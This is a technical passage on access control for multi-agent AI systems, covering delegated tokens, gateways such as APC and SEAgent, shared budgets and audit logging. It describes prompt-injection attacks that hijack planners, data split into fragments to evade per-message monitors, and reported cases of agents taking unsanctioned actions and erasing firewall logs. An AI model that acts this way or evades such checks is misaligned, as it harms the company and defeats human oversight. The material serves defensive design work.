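After the manager logs in and approves the job, the authorization server issues the planner a token. The planner can use this token only to obtain narrower ones. The ledger doesn't accept it, because the planner never reads the ledger. When the planner asks for a worker to check supplier 137, the harness sends the server the planner's token and the worker's SPIFFE credential. The server returns a token for supplier 137 that works only with worker 137's private key.

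Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. The server can work out the result by keeping only the permissions that appear in both the planner's scope and the template for supplier workers:

scope of worker 137 = scope of planner ∩ scope of template

Muruaga uses the same rule and has infrastructure, rather than the agent, apply it. The token exchange standard doesn't require this narrowing, so the company has to configure it.

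A hijacked planner can't give a worker access to payroll, because payroll is outside the planner's own scope. But the rule does let it give worker 137 access to supplier 12's records, even if that worker's invoice came from another supplier, because the planner may pass on access to any of the 200 suppliers and the template permits any one of them. To prevent this, the harness should take the supplier number from the mailbox record of who sent the invoice, not from the planner.

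The payment worker's authority should bypass the planner, because a hijacked planner could pass on any payment authority in its own token. The manager can approve the payments separately, and the server can then issue a token directly to the payment worker. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, an OAuth extension still in draft, which can tie authority to the details of one transaction. An attacker who steals one can't raise the amount or use it for another payment. But this doesn't protect against the false bank account if the account number was already wrong when the server issued the token.

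With token exchange, no worker can start without the authorization server. Under the MCP rules, a worker that uses separate servers for the mailbox and the ledger needs a token for each, so the job begins with 400 exchanges. That isn't many for a modern server, but they all arrive at once.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the harness narrow a token without contacting the server. The issuer keeps a secret key K and uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. The issuer signs the token's identifier, and each later holder can add a restriction by using the previous code as the next key:

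s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read orders and payments of suppliers 1–200")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier 137 only")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "expires at 10:05")

The harness gives worker 137 the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but not the earlier codes. The worker can add a fourth restriction. It would need s₂ to remove the expiry time, and it can't compute s₂ from s₃. The ledger holds K, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with s₃ and check that the request satisfies every restriction.

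Because the issuer isn't involved, it has no record that worker 137 had a token. The ledger can read the restrictions, but they don't identify who added them. The harness could add a line naming worker 137, but the name would only be as reliable as the harness. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires.

The ledger also has to store K, and anyone who steals K can create unrestricted tokens. Biscuit, a newer design, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which the ledger can check without holding a secret.

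Macaroons would suit a large swarm in which planners start sub-planners and a central server can't keep up with requests for credentials. For the invoice job, they would save only a few hundred requests a month, and the company would lose the server's record of who received which credentials. An off-the-shelf ledger is also much more likely to accept OAuth tokens than macaroons. For this company, exchanging tokens and binding them to each worker's key is probably the best choice.

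### How long a worker's token should last

Suppose the company exchanges tokens but leaves their lifetime at one hour. Each worker ends after four minutes, and its ledger token remains valid for another 56. Across the 200 workers that makes

200 × (60 − 4) = 11,200 minutes ≈ 187 token-hours

of authority that no worker needs. The workers use about 13 of the 200 token-hours the server issued, so 93% of it serves only a possible thief. If each worker has a mailbox token as well, the unused total doubles to about 373.

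| Token lifetime | Unused ledger authority per job |
| --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 187 token-hours |
| 15 minutes | 37 token-hours |
| 10 minutes | 20 token-hours |
| 5 minutes | 3 token-hours |

An attacker who finds one of the one-hour tokens in a log can access one supplier's records for at most 56 minutes after the worker ends. An attacker could get the full 187 hours of access only by copying all the tokens at once, for instance from the harness's memory.

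A short lifetime doesn't make up for a broad scope. If each token opened all 200 suppliers' records, a program making 500 queries a minute could query every supplier once in 24 seconds, well within a five-minute lifetime. The company should narrow the scope before it shortens the lifetime.

Very short lifetimes can also interrupt legitimate work. If the ledger is slow and a worker needs six minutes, a five-minute token expires before the worker finishes. The harness can check that the worker is still running and request a new token for it. OAuth also has refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Carleton's design bans them because giving one to a worker would defeat the purpose of short lifetimes.

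In Carleton's design, an agent first receives a signed statement and then trades it for an access token. Both need short lifetimes, because a thief who copies the statement may be able to trade it just before it expires and then use the token for its full lifetime. The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. If a thief copies it from worker 137 and trades it at the last moment for a one-hour token, the thief has access until 61 minutes after the worker ended.

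Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking credentials. This is reasonable for a five-minute token, which will usually expire before anyone notices it was stolen, but the company still needs a way to revoke credentials that last longer.

### A test of delegation with hijacked agents

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. Even then, the agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority, a stolen credential must not work for another program, and the log must show who was responsible. The paper also assumes that the authorization server and the software checking each call are sound.

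They consider four threats:

- Planted text tricks an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker (the confused deputy).
- An attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Planted text makes an agent seek or use permissions its task doesn't require.
- An attacker takes over a worker that has more authority than its task requires.

From these they derive eight requirements. They judged which existing standards could meet each one directly, and how far the MCP authorization rules go by default:

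| Requirement | Standards that meet it directly | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step's authority traces back to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each step | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Credentials work only for the program they belong to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | Several, including OAuth and SPIFFE | Yes |
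| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches whatever checks the tokens | None | Partly |
| A complete log reveals any tampering | None | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

No standard covers the whole list, so a company has to combine several. The verdicts on MCP are less certain than they look. In a second table in the paper, MCP gets no credit for rotation and revocation and partial credit for the log, the reverse of the verdicts here. The partial credit for tying credentials to a program is also generous, because MCP limits a token to one server but doesn't stop a thief who steals worker 137's ledger token from using it at the ledger.

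#### Four frameworks, three methods

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple agent system that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what was permitted. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the system met none of the eight requirements.

The results for real software are more informative, although the researchers ran only one of the four products, LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They replaced the model with a script that requested tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran those tools. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP.

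| | How they examined it | Threats its defaults prevent | Requirements it meets by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Token theft, partly | One fully, several partly |

None of the three frameworks claims to control access, and developers can add their own checks, so the finding describes missing features rather than bugs. It is still useful because a developer may assume that a popular framework restricts its workers. Dantuluri and Sundi report that Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, so the result for that framework is fairly well supported.

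A good specification doesn't guarantee good practice. Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

#### The broker

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. At each delegation, it issues a new short-lived token that covers only the worker's task and works only with the worker's identity. It checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model, and it logs the delegation chain. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

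The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or delegating a token that the attacker didn't hold. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers expected, a stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Binding a token to worker 137 therefore protects it only if an attacker can't impersonate that worker.

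The main experiment measured how much an attacker could reach through one compromised worker. It used 2,000 randomly generated delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each consisting of one tool used on one resource. The worker could always perform all 8,100 actions with a shared bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

The ratio depends on how small the tasks are and how large the environment is, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. Doubling the environment would have doubled the ratio without making the broker any better. The more important result is that the worker could take only the actions its task required. In the invoice job, a supplier worker needs two such actions, reading one attachment and querying one supplier's records. The shared account allows 400, and would allow 800 if the company took on 200 more suppliers, while narrowed tokens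 would allow two in both cases.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the invoice job's 2,000 calls would add about 5 milliseconds. These timings come from a minimal program running on a laptop. A company would probably run the broker as a separate service, and the network would then add far more delay than the check, though still little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

#### What the broker can't stop

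Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. The product uses different mechanisms from the broker, and the paper's results don't apply to it. The researchers haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They also haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks they criticize or tried it with a live model. The lack of a live model matters less than the artificial test environment, because they already assume the worst about the model. In the tests, every task came with a list of permitted actions. Real tasks arrive in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into such a list. Kasselman and colleagues also leave that step out of their draft.

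The broker blocks a confused deputy attack only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's scope. The payment worker's scope covers submitting payments, so the broker would allow a payment to the false account that supplier 137 provided unless the token also restricted payments to the correct account number. The broker would also allow the false report that led to the payment.

### Where the standards stand

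Companies that want their agents to work with other companies' software need shared rules for recording and narrowing delegation. These would probably come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it.

At a meeting of the OAuth group on June 1, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation should work. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), he said he couldn't process all the drafts, even with help from AI. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Fletcher also argued that naming a user and an actor, as token exchange does, isn't enough to represent agents.

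Three days later the IETF approved the group's new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which adds work on authorizing automated agents that act for users, including across organizations. The charter sets December 2026 as the target for submitting OAuth 2.1 and transaction tokens for approval but gives no date for the work on agents.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most progress. The IETF's group on workload identity adopted it, and by September 9 the group's own version had replaced the original. The draft defines no new protocol, and one of its authors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." A participant in a June meeting said it read more like a shopping list of standards (IETF, 2026). Both descriptions seem fair. NIST is considering many of the same standards for its own project.

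Other drafts suggest that combining existing standards won't be enough. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Token Exchange lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the list. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) says that existing tokens suit a single organization and a small number of delegations. An earlier draft on letting agents act for users has expired.

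These gaps matter less to the invoice job, which runs inside one company, than to a swarm that spans several. Token exchange, mutual TLS and DPoP are finished standards, SPIFFE is already widely used, and the company can run the authorization server and write its own rule for narrowing permissions. If a supplier's agent contacted the planner directly, the two companies would have to agree privately on how to read each other's delegation chains. At the June meeting, Kasselman distinguished quick fixes to existing OAuth systems from replacing the underlying infrastructure, which he expected to take nearly a decade.

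## Checking each action, and combinations of actions, outside the model

A narrow token limits worker 137 to one supplier's records, but it doesn't adjust to what the worker has already done or what other workers do with its findings. For that, the company needs a policy enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action as it comes up. It usually runs as a gateway between the agents and their tools. The harness sends every tool call through the gateway, and a refused call never reaches the ledger, however persuasively the model words it. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting," doesn't provide this protection because the model can ignore it.

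Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is a simple gateway that checks each call using only the caller's token. That isn't enough when the harm comes from a combination of calls.

### When every step is allowed

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes an employee who asks an agent to summarize a confidential quarterly report and draft a message about it. The agent may read the report because the employee may, and it may also write summaries, draft messages and send them. A gateway that checks each call separately allows all four steps, and the confidential figures leave the company. Permanently removing the agent's permission to read confidential reports or to send messages would stop ordinary work. The architecture instead blocks the agent from sending messages outside the company once it has read something confidential, or asks the employee before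 a message is sent.

With a single agent, the gateway only has to track what that agent has read. In a swarm, one worker can read a confidential report and save a summary in a shared folder, and another can email that summary. The second worker never opened the report, so checking each worker's history separately wouldn't catch the leak. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which proposes a gateway that keeps no history, acknowledges that a planner could get a forbidden job past it by dividing the job into permitted actions.

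One remedy is to label the data. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a worker that reads something sensitive passes the label "sensitive" to any file it writes, and the file passes the label to any worker that reads it. The gateway then blocks that worker from sending anything out unless an authorized step has removed the sensitive content from the file.

Labels are harder to apply when no single piece looks sensitive. If one worker contributes "12" and another "34," an agent that joins them has the access code 1234. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, split protected records among workers in this way. Checking each message separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, or 86%, while checking the combined messages allowed none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 authorized actions. The researchers designed every fragment to pass its own check,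 so the 86% doesn't measure how often such leaks happen. When models wrote the messages, the agent joining them recovered a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases. The combined check depends on knowing which fragments belong together. When the fragments were spread over as many workers as possible, the system failed to connect them in 19 of 168 cases.

Some leaks don't show up even in a complete record of one job. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when a manager is free but not why she is busy. The assistant might offer Tuesday when her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Both days are free, so either offer is fine on its own. An observer would have to compare the two runs to tell that the reason for the appointment affected the answer. Pandey and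 colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any leak of this kind, because each run alone complies with the rule and flagging it would be a false alarm.

For most companies, the more pressing problem is probably data theft, where an agent reads sensitive data and then sends it out. A gateway that keeps a record of earlier actions can help prevent this. In the same paper, a live agent broke a limit on combined disclosures in 22 of 60 runs, and a check that considered the disclosures together stopped all of these violations.

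### Scopes, purposes and budgets

Muruaga calls his authorization system the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). At the start of a session, infrastructure outside the model creates and signs a record of what the agents may do. This record follows the delegation chain, and the gateway consults it before every action. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not both occur in the session. When an agent delegates work, the infrastructure combines its scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

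S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

For resources, actions and data, this is the same narrowing that an authorization server can apply to tokens. By contrast, the new agent gets every prohibition that appears in either scope, so prohibitions can be added along the chain but never removed.

To see the rule at work, suppose the company lets supplier workers email a supplier about a missing page.

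| | Planner | Role for checking supplier 137 | Worker 137 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources (R) | Invoices and ledger records of suppliers 1–200, outgoing mail | Invoice and ledger records of supplier 137, outgoing mail, a notes folder | Invoice and ledger records of supplier 137, outgoing mail |
| Actions (A) | Read invoices, read the ledger, email outsiders | Read invoices, read the ledger, email outsiders, save notes | Read invoices, read the ledger, email outsiders |
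| Data (D) | Supplier data | Supplier data, public data | Supplier data |
| Prohibited pairs (X) | Read the ledger and email outsiders | Read invoices and change supplier details | Both pairs |

Worker 137 has no permission to change supplier details, so that prohibition doesn't affect it. Under the other prohibition, the gateway blocks the worker from emailing anyone outside the company once it has read the ledger. The rule ignores order, so a worker that has emailed the supplier can no longer open the ledger, even though emailing first leaks nothing.

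APC keeps one history of actions for the whole session, so if all 202 agents belong to the same session, the gateway can catch a theft in which one worker reads data and another sends it. For the same reason, once any worker opens the ledger, none of the 200 workers can email a supplier about a missing page. The company would have to send those questions in a separate session or have a person send them.

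Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, X contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. When the agent requests the later action of the pair, the earlier one is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. This assumes that the gateway decides one request at a time. Otherwise one worker could ask to read while another asks to send, and both requests could pass because neither action was in the history yet. The proof also assumes that someone has identified every dangerous pair.

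For thefts that take more steps, an administrator can prohibit a sequence of actions, such as reading a document, writing it to a file and then sending the file to a colleague.

The record also contains a purpose, declared in advance by the person starting the session, that states the objective, the resources and actions needed for it, and anything off limits. If the purpose is to reconcile September's invoices, the gateway can refuse a request to open payroll even when the planner's scope would allow it. The purpose can also override the ban on a prohibited pair of actions by explicitly authorizing both. This helps when a legitimate job needs both actions, but it also allows the misuse that the ban was meant to prevent.

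Lastly, six budgets limit the length of the delegation chain, the cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across business domains, and computing costs. A person must approve the exact action and its details for each high-impact action, and the agent can use that approval only once. The gateway refuses any action it can't record in the log.

### Why blast radius can't grow along a chain

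APC gives each resource a blast score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people and systems an action on the resource could affect, 40% on how hard the effects are to reverse, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's example, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and an email to an outsider scores 0.78. The blast-radius budget limits the total blast score an agent can use up.

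Number the agents along a chain, with agent i receiving its authority from agent i − 1. Agent i can reach a resource r only if r is in its scope and its score fits within the remaining budget:

reach(i) = {r in Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ ceilingᵢ − spentᵢ}

Muruaga's theorem is that this set never grows from one agent to the next:

reach(i) ⊆ reach(i − 1)

A worker can reach only resources that its parent could also reach. The rule for combining scopes ensures that every resource in the worker's scope was also in its parent's. The worker also can't have more budget left than its parent, because its ceiling can't be higher and everything the parent has already used counts against the worker too. The same is true of each further delegation.

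In the invoice job, the delegation chain runs from the finance manager to the planner to worker 137. If the planner has 0.8 of its budget left, worker 137 can't use a resource that scores more than 0.8. But a worker could still have as much reach as the planner, since the theorem only rules out an increase in reach. To reduce a worker's reach, the company has to write narrower roles or use APC's default of cutting the ceiling by 30% at each step.

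The theorem also uses a narrower definition of blast radius than the one used so far, which includes only what an agent can reach through its own actions. Worker 137's false report affects a payment that worker 137 could never submit itself. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, because the payment worker isn't below worker 137 in the delegation chain.

### Ten workers and one budget

Suppose the planner has 0.8 of its budget left and starts ten workers, each of which inherits that amount. No worker has more than the planner had, as the theorem requires. But if each worker spends its full amount, the ten together spend 8, ten times what the planner could have spent alone.

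This doesn't happen if the workers draw on one shared counter, but Muruaga's paper doesn't establish that APC has one. He describes the authorization state as belonging to the session and says that infrastructure updates the spending before each action, which might suggest a single counter. However, his definition counts spending along the chain up to a given agent, and his proof only needs each child to inherit what its parent has spent. Nothing in the paper makes worker 138 inherit what worker 137 has spent. His 99 test scenarios for delegation also follow chains of two to eight steps. A company that wants a limit on the whole swarm therefore has to add that limit itself.

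Emails to outsiders, at 0.78 each, show how much depends on the choice:

| How the ten workers get their budget | Budget per worker | Most they can spend together | Outside emails they can send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each gets a copy of the planner's budget | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| All draw on one counter | Up to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The planner divides its budget equally | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |

If each of 200 workers had its own copy of the budget, together they could send 200 emails. Dividing the budget avoids this, but here each worker's share would be too small even to change a calendar entry. Equal shares work well for small, interchangeable units such as tokens or database queries, while a shared counter is better for a few large actions, such as payments.

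Even when workers inherit their budgets only from their parent, the infrastructure has to keep those budgets up to date. If the planner has 0.8 left when it starts a worker and then spends another 0.3, the planner has 0.5 left but the worker still has 0.8, unless the system also deducts that 0.3 from the worker's budget.

Other designs address the problem among siblings. In *Concordat* (2026), handing work to another agent removes the allowance from the parent, so the two can't both use it. *L3M* (2026) treats a child's budget as a loan and refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the children's budgets to total no more than the parent's, and suggests holding back 10–15% for unexpected needs. It reports no violations of this rule in 50 trials. In one of these trials, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before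 the system stopped it, because the system learned how many tokens a model call had used only after the call ended. A gateway doesn't have this problem with emails or payments because it can count them before sending them.

The IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft standard, would require all programs that share a budget to use the same authoritative record. A company that can't arrange this may claim only that it limits each program separately. Separate limits can still allow many risky requests in total. In a test of the *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), which checks each agent independently, N coordinated agents could make 3N high-risk requests before the system had blocked them all. At that rate, 200 workers could make 600 such requests.

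Enforcing a shared limit outside the model is more reliable than telling agents how much remains. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports on teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded the limit in all five trials when they couldn't see the running count, and in four of five when they could. They never exceeded it when the harness kept the count and refused the 21st run. Five trials per setup is very few, but the last result depends little on the sample size because the harness blocked extra runs whether or not the agents cooperated.

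A shared counter can still allow too many payments when a reply gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a grant that allows two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation never arrives, so the system assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the company has made three payments under a grant for two. The remedy is to keep A's allowance reserved until the payment system confirms whether the payment happened, however long that takes.

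### How well APC blocked inserted attacks

Muruaga's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks that come with attacks. An attack that the model resisted would not have tested the gateway, so he didn't rely on the model to make the harmful call. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, his program inserted the attacker's intended call, taken from the benchmark's answer key. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the test covered 609 combinations of a user task and an attack.

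He also ran the gateway on prepared cases from InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, without a live agent.

| Attack | Succeeded without APC | Succeeded with APC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo: stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying files or emails, or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating calendars, bookings or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |
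| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm in one action (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

Theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, so prohibiting that pair of actions can stop it. Destruction and manipulation often take only one step, and for those APC relies mostly on the declared purpose. Adding a false calendar entry is the same type of action as adding a genuine one, so when the user's task involved writing to the calendar, the purpose allowed both. In the office tasks, 30% of the false calendar entries got through. This kind of overlap accounts for 14 of the 18 successful attacks across AgentDojo. The other four deleted files, and they succeeded because nobody had prohibited reading and deleting in the same session.

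The zeros show that the gateway enforces its rules, but they're weaker evidence that a company would write the right ones. Muruaga wrote rules for each group of tasks and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. When he removed one prohibited pair from the InjecAgent rules, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. A company's first set of rules will probably have more than one gap. The number of rules is manageable, though, since each group of tasks needed three to nine prohibited pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

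He also tried attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. The gateway stopped all but one, which read data in one session and sent it out in another, because APC keeps no history between sessions. That gap matters for the invoice job if the planner keeps notes from month to month.

In 949 test pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, APC reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, from about 84% to 70%, when it refused every action that needed approval. With simulated human approval, the loss was 8.6 points, although that assumes someone is always available to approve. When APC refused all such actions, the drop was largest in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%, probably because legitimate payments also tend to follow reading something. This is a drawback for companies that want to protect payments.

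Speed is much less of a concern. A full check on an idle laptop took a median of 0.05 milliseconds and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. At the median speed, checking all 2,000 calls in the invoice job one after another would take a tenth of a second. Network delays would add to that, and Muruaga didn't measure the gateway under many simultaneous requests.

Progent, which limits individual tools with hand-written rules, also stopped every attack in the same comparison and left agents about as useful as APC did.

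### Following information from tool to tool

In January 2026, seven months before Muruaga's paper, Ji and colleagues published SEAgent, a defense against the five classes of attack they had identified. It uses mandatory access control, an older approach in which central rules apply to every program and no program can exempt itself.

APC remembers which types of action have occurred, whereas SEAgent records where information has gone. It draws a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, and adds an arrow whenever one passes something to another. Labels describe each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents and databases have simpler labels. An administrator then writes rules about paths through the graph, such as

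tool A → * → tool B

where the asterisk stands for whatever lies between the two tools. The researchers' main rule against planted text denies the action if A returned unfiltered outside material and B would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. Because the rule covers the whole path, passing the request through another agent doesn't get around it. In one demonstration, a malicious search agent asked a trusted agent to unlock a front door. SEAgent traced the request back to the search agent and blocked it, even though the trusted agent had permission to open the lock.

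SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%. On an extended version of InjecAgent, 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded without a defense, depending on the attack type, and none succeeded with SEAgent. On harmless tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when a task used one or two tools. With three or more tools, the false alarm rate was 5.13%, from two cases. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered," before saving health data or booking an appointment.

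SEAgent's speed, token use and accuracy depended on how it handled conversations. It clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request, and a separate language model retrieves whatever earlier material the next request needs. With this memory switched on, single-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83 and used about a third more tokens. Average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. In longer tasks with several agents, the memory reduced token use by 32–39%, because agents no longer had to keep everything in their contexts.

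The researchers measured those savings in a test that enforced no security rules, because the tools were only simulated. The test therefore can't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate work in a swarm. The evidence that SEAgent protects against attacks between agents comes from case studies, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks.

| | APC | SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
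| What it remembers | Types of action used in the session | Paths between users, tools, agents and databases |
| If no prohibition matches | Allows the action only if it fits the scope, purpose and budget | Allows the action |
| Details of an action, such as an account number | Ties an approval to them but doesn't judge them | Can match them against a text pattern |
| Data theft in benchmarks | 0% | 0% |
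| Effect on ordinary tasks | 8.6 to 13.9 points fewer completed | From 7.9 points less accurate to 4.5 points more, without its memory |
| Average or median time to check | 0.05 milliseconds | 3 to 6 milliseconds |
| Evidence on delegation or several agents | 99 scripted chains | Case studies |

The usefulness figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't show that SEAgent preserves more usefulness. Muruaga also compared APC with a simplified imitation of SEAgent on the InjecAgent cases. APC let through 29.2% of attacks overall, and the imitation let through 29.5%.

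In a swarm, tracking the flow of information has a clear advantage over remembering types of action. If worker 12 reads the ledger, SEAgent need not restrict worker 137 unless information passes between them. But in the invoice job, everything passes through the planner. Once the planner has read 200 reports based on outside attachments, every payment it requests traces back to unfiltered material. SEAgent's main rule would therefore block all 199 legitimate payments along with the payment to the false account.

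The company could configure SEAgent to ask a person instead of blocking. The person can refuse, allow the action once, or always allow the pattern. A tired reviewer facing 200 prompts will be tempted to always allow it, and that permanent exception would also cover next month's fraud, because the false payment follows the same path as the legitimate ones.

#### Letting less information through

Restrictions can build up until an agent can't finish its work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that address this common problem by looking for another permitted way to complete the task. One of them, *APPA* (2026), lets an agent open risky material in a temporary branch, which can return only a result in a fixed format. The parent agent then continues without the restrictions that the material would have caused. In 1,320 protected test runs,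 no attack succeeded, and usefulness ranged from 64.2% to 91%.

The invoice job could use the same idea. If each supplier worker could return only "match" or "mismatch" and an amount, worker 137 could not send the planner a bank account number. It could still report a false match, so the format limits what an attacker can do but does not ensure that the report is true.

### Permitted but wrong

To stop the payment to supplier 137's false account without blocking legitimate payments, the gateway has to compare the account number with something the attacker can't change. The company could set the gateway to refuse any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier records, and let only an employee who has phoned the supplier change those records.

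This is separation of duty, the old rule that nobody should both set up a payment and approve it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) explains why it suits multi-agent systems. If a rule requires one agent to create the conditions for an action and another to take it, an attacker has to control at least two agents. Here, an employee would take one of the two roles, so hijacking a second agent wouldn't help.

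Such a check protects the account number but not the decision to pay. If supplier 137 bills the company for goods that never arrived, and the worker reports a match, the payment goes to the correct account with every permission in order. APC limits what agents may do and in what combinations, but Muruaga explicitly excludes the problem of whether a particular permitted action is the right one. SEAgent doesn't check this either, since it allows whatever its rules don't cover. An agent can also choose a harmful action without an attacker. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing with safety filters disabled took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They used internet access that the institute had deliberately given them.

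## Watching, revoking and reconstructing what workers did

A gateway blocks only what its rules forbid, so some harmful actions will get through. The company then has to stop whatever is still running and work out what happened, often after the workers involved have ended.

### What a log entry must contain

Suppose the invoice job starts at 10:00 and the supplier workers finish by 10:04. At 10:05 the payment worker submits 200 payments, including one to the false account given for supplier 137, then ends. The gateway allows all of them because nobody has yet set it to compare account numbers with the supplier records. Three weeks later supplier 137, whose mailbox an outsider had broken into, asks why it hasn't been paid.

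Here are two ways the company could have logged that payment:

| | Poor entry | Good entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 10:05 | 10:05:00.114 |
| Job and person | | September reconciliation, started by the finance manager |
| Agent | Payment account | Payment worker, launch 202 |
| Parent | | Planner, launch 1 |
| Task | | Pay the 200 reconciled invoices |
| Token | | Identifier P-1, issued on the manager's approval, submits payments only |
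| Tool call | Submit payment | Submit payment to supplier 137, $4,200, account ending 9051 |
| Result | OK | Gateway allowed it; payment system queued it as number 137 |
| Cause | | Planner's message, citing worker 137's report |

The poor entry shows an investigator only that something using the payment account made a payment. The good entry lets the investigator follow the parents up to the finance manager, who started the job, and follow the causes back to worker 137's report and then to the attachment the worker read, where the false account number came from. The log needs both trails because the manager authorized the job but had nothing to do with the false number.

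The cause is the hardest field to fill in. The harness has a record of the 200 reports in the planner's context, but not of which ones the model relied on. The company can require the planner to cite a report for each payment, and the harness can check that the report contains the payment's account number. A misled planner could still cite the wrong report, but a failed check is a reason to hold the payment.

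The harness and the gateway, not the agents, should write these entries, and they can copy some of the fields from the token. The IETF draft *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) defines a token field that records the delegation chain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes records that tie every action to the credential used and the person who authorized it. Neither is an established standard, but a company can already record the same information in its own log. It should log the token's identifier, never the token.

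#### Keeping agents out of the log

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person approves it.

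A company can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries together. Each entry gets a short code, computed with a hash function H from the entry and the code before it:

code₁₃₇ = H(code₁₃₆, entry₁₃₇)

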